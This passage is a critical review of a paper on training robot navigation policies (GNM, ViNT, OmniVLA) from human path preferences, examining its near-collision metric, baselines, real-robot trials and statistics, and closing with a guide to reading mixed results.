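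Both paths in a pair start from the same state, and nobody has to drive a robot into danger to get an example of a bad path. But annotators have to judge the paths by what they expect to happen, because a single picture doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is walking and no robot drove the alternatives to show what would happen.

Eight annotators produced 1.13 million preference pairs. Split equally, that would be about 141,000 pairs each, or roughly 118 hours of work per annotator at three seconds a pair. But the training and validation images came from 99 recordings, so there are more than 11,000 pairs per recording. Neighbouring images in one drive look almost identical, so judging fifty successive frames of one pedestrian adds far less information than judging fifty different pedestrians.

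The main method then discards most of this detail and trains the policy to imitate only the path that people preferred most for each image. The researchers retrained all of GNM and ViNT this way, but only about 3% of OmniVLA's 7.5 billion weights.

The November 2026 revision of the paper also includes a policy trained on a learned reward. The reward model predicts 83% of held-out comparisons correctly, with a loss of 0.45, versus 0.69 for guessing. Training on this reward keeps the information about how the other paths compared with each other.

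### Near-collisions on recorded images

The researchers first tested the policies on images from the 25 recordings kept out of training. For each image, a policy planned a short path, and a program measured the distance from that path to the nearest obstacle in a laser scan taken at the same moment.

| Model | Training | Near-collisions | Distance from preferred path | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
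| GNM | Baseline | 5,529 | 1.95 m | 2.16 m |
| GNM | Preferred paths | 2,219 | 0.81 m | 2.99 m |
| GNM | Learned reward | 2,156 | 0.80 m | 3.03 m |
| ViNT | Baseline | 5,192 | 1.81 m | 2.25 m |
| ViNT | Preferred paths | 3,848 | 1.32 m | 2.51 m |
| ViNT | Learned reward | 3,497 | 0.89 m | 2.60 m |
| OmniVLA | Baseline | 2,453 | 0.63 m | 2.76 m |
| OmniVLA | Preferred paths | 897 | 0.32 m | 3.03 m |
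| OmniVLA | Learned reward | 845 | 0.31 m | 3.16 m |

Every measure improves for all three models. The headline result for imitating preferred paths is 49.7% fewer near-collisions, which is the average of the relative reductions for GNM (59.9%), ViNT (25.9%) and OmniVLA (63.4%). Adding up the counts first gives a similar reduction of 47.1%, from 13,174 to 6,964. Neither figure shows that ViNT improved less than half as much as the other two models.

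The results give these counts without the total number of planned paths. GNM's baseline had problems on about 55% of its paths if each model planned 10,000, but only 5.5% if each planned 100,000. The relative reduction is the same either way, but a policy with the higher rate is unusable, while one with the lower rate might need only a safety filter. Without the total, readers also can't calculate a confidence interval, which would have to account for thousands of similar images coming from only 25 drives.

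A near-collision here means that the planned path comes within one robot width of an obstacle, presumably measured from the robot's centre. For a robot 50 cm wide, a path 49 cm from a wall would leave a 24 cm gap and still count as a near-collision. A path straight through the wall would also count, and the total doesn't show how many of the avoided near-collisions were paths through an obstacle.

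Moving pedestrians also make the measurement less reliable, because the program checks the whole path against where they stood at the start. It can count a path as dangerous for crossing a spot a pedestrian is about to leave, or as safe even though it crosses a spot a pedestrian is about to enter.

The test also doesn't measure progress. Seneviratne and colleagues report that the aligned policies sometimes slowed down or stopped in the example scenes, and a very short path has fewer chances to come near anything. Stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the planned paths also moved closer to the ones people preferred, which usually make progress. But the policy was trained to imitate those same kinds of paths, so this second measure tests imitation and isn't independent evidence of safety.

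Each plan also starts from a position a human driver had reached, so tests on recorded images would never reveal a policy that drifts a little every second and ends up somewhere no driver would have gone.

### Which baseline?

The value of the comparison depends on what the baselines learned from. In the body of the paper, Seneviratne and colleagues describe them as the three models after fine-tuning on the paths recorded in SCAND. Those would be excellent baselines, since both versions of each model would learn from SCAND and differ mainly in which path they imitate.

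However, the abstract calls the comparison models pretrained baselines and reports the same 49.7% reduction in near-collisions. If those models weren't trained on SCAND, some of the improvement could come from adapting to its robots, cameras and walkways, and the comparison would lack a version trained on the recorded paths. The abstract may be out of date, since it gives a 24.4% improvement in success for the real robot, while the results in the body give 28.9 percentage points. But the near-collision figure is the same in both places, so one of the two descriptions of the baselines must be wrong. Until the researchers clarify which, it is unclear how much of the reduction came from people's preferences.

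The results also lack a comparison with a simple rule, such as picking, for each image, the drawn path that stays farthest from the obstacles in the laser scan. This rule would need no annotators, and it might do very well here because the test uses the same kind of scan to identify near-collisions. If it matched *CHOP*, the annotators would have contributed little to avoiding obstacles, though they might still have helped with efficiency.

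### Five runs at a time on a walking robot

The researchers then tested all nine policies on a four-legged Vision60 robot. In an open indoor space, a pedestrian walked towards the robot and blocked the direct route. In a corridor with glass walls and pillars, pedestrians approached from either side. Between rows of desks, two pedestrians approached one after the other. The controller that moved the robot along the planned path had no obstacle avoidance, so it couldn't correct a bad path.

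All the success rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per combination, and the November version confirms this, with 135 runs in total. Each cell below gives arrivals out of five, the average number of collisions or human interventions per run, and the average share of the route completed.

| Policy | Open space | Glass corridor | Rows of desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM, baseline | 3 / 0.4 / 80% | 0 / 1.4 / 36% | 0 / 1.8 / 41% |
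| GNM, preferred paths | 5 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 1.2 / 46% | 3 / 0.4 / 80% |
| GNM, learned reward | 5 / 0 / 100% | 1 / 1.1 / 58% | 3 / 0.4 / 78% |
| ViNT, baseline | 0 / 1.0 / 36% | 0 / 1.0 / 63% | 2 / 0.8 / 65% |
| ViNT, preferred paths | 0 / 0 / 89% | 1 / 1.8 / 52% | 2 / 1.2 / 56% |
| ViNT, learned reward | 1 / 0 / 92% | 1 / 0 / 62% | 2 / 0 / 82% |
| OmniVLA, baseline | 0 / 0 / 24% | 4 / 0.2 / 91% | 0 / 2.0 / 48% |
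| OmniVLA, preferred paths | 1 / 0.2 / 47% | 5 / 0 / 100% | 5 / 0 / 100% |
| OmniVLA, learned reward | 2 / 0.2 / 20% | 5 / 0.2 / 100% | 5 / 0 / 100% |

Two of these numbers can't be right. An average of 1.1 events over five runs would require a total of 5.5 events. If two of OmniVLA's five runs with the learned reward reached the goal, those two alone bring its average coverage of the open space to about 40%, so the reported 20% makes the policy look worse than it was.

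Across all scenarios, the baselines arrived in 9 of 45 runs, the policies trained on preferred paths in 22, and those trained on the learned reward in 25. The policies trained on preferred paths improved on the baselines by 29 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 48. The difference is real for these policies in these three places, but its size is very uncertain.

Individual cells provide much weaker evidence. Only OmniVLA's change among the desks, from zero arrivals to five, would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008), and even that narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0056 for nine comparisons. That cell also accounts for 5 of the 13 extra arrivals. Still, dismissing the result would be unreasonable, because the robot's collisions and interventions in that cell fell from ten in five runs to none.

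The paper reports an average reduction of 46.4% in collisions and interventions with preferred paths. This figure again averages three relative changes, but here the average hides an increase for one policy. Collisions and interventions fell by 56% for GNM and 91% for OmniVLA, but rose by 7% for ViNT, from 14 to 15 in 15 runs.

These figures also combine physical contacts with human interventions, and an operator who knew which policy was running could have intervened sooner when it was the one they trusted less.

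The robot's clearance figures are puzzling. Clearance rose by 6.8% on average with preferred paths, but fell in three of the nine cells: GNM in the glass corridor, ViNT among the desks and OmniVLA in the open space. More seriously, ViNT's baseline averaged one collision or intervention per run in the open space, yet its clearance there was 4.19 m. A robot that has to be stopped to avoid a pedestrian has usually come much closer than that. The figure is probably the distance to the nearest obstacle averaged over the run, which would depend mostly on how much empty floor the room had. The open space also accounts for most of each model's total clearance, so it strongly affects the 6.8%, although wider margins matter least there.

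### Why ViNT did worse, and the effect of getting further

Seneviratne and colleagues say that after ViNT was trained on preferred paths, the paths it planned varied widely in quality. Some avoided pedestrians and others seemed to steer into them, which they think may explain the inconsistent results on the robot. They also attribute ViNT's smaller gains to differences in what the base models can do and how they adapt, but this mostly restates the finding.

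Collisions may also rise because a policy that gets further meets more obstacles. OmniVLA's baseline had no collisions or interventions in the open space, but it covered only a quarter of the route and never arrived. After training on preferred paths, the model covered nearly half the route, arrived once and had one collision or intervention in five runs.

In the glass corridor and among the desks, however, ViNT had more events after training on preferred paths even though it completed less of the route, so greater exposure can't explain the increase. Divided by the share of the route completed, events rose from 1.6 to 3.5 per full route in the corridor and from 1.2 to 2.1 among the desks. With five runs per cell, these increases could still be due to chance.

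Across all nine cells, the same division makes *CHOP*'s results look better than its headline figure. The baselines had about 1.8 events per completed route and the policies trained on preferred paths had about 0.7, a 60% reduction, compared with 44% using the raw counts. This calculation assumes that a full route involves the same amount of exposure in every scenario, which is only roughly true.

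With the learned reward, ViNT had no collisions or interventions in 15 runs, compared with 14 for its baseline, so it can evidently avoid people. But it reached the goal in only 4 of those runs. The other 11 covered most of the route on average before ending. The robot may have stopped, wandered or run out of time, but the results have no column for timeouts. Seneviratne and colleagues credit the learned reward with both more safety and better progress towards the goal. For ViNT, the safety improvement is clear, but the better progress amounts to only two more arrivals than the baseline.

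### Reading mixed results

Mixed results are common enough that it helps to decide beforehand how to read them. In the table, "more" and "fewer" mean differences too large to attribute to chance, and "unchanged" means the test found no clear difference.

| Aligned policy compared with the unaligned one | What developers can conclude | What they still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer collisions; arrivals and timeouts unchanged | It is safer in the scenes they tested | Whether a policy with the same extra training but no preferences does as well |
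| Fewer collisions, more timeouts | It hits things less often and finishes less often | Collisions per arrival, and what the robot does in the runs that time out |
| More clearance, collisions unchanged | It gives people more room | Whether the interval for collisions is narrow enough to rule out a harmful rise |
| More clearance, more collisions | It is more dangerous, even if a typical pass is wider | What it hits, and whether the clearance figure leaves out failed runs |
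| More collisions, more of the route completed | It gets further, at some cost | Collisions over the stretches that both policies completed |
| Fewer near-collisions in planned paths, no driving test | Its plans stay further from obstacles | Collisions when the robot follows its own plans |
| Less clearance, but people prefer it | It suits the people they asked | The closest passes, and people who don't know the robot |
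| No clear difference in anything | Very little, if the test was small | How large a difference the intervals still allow |
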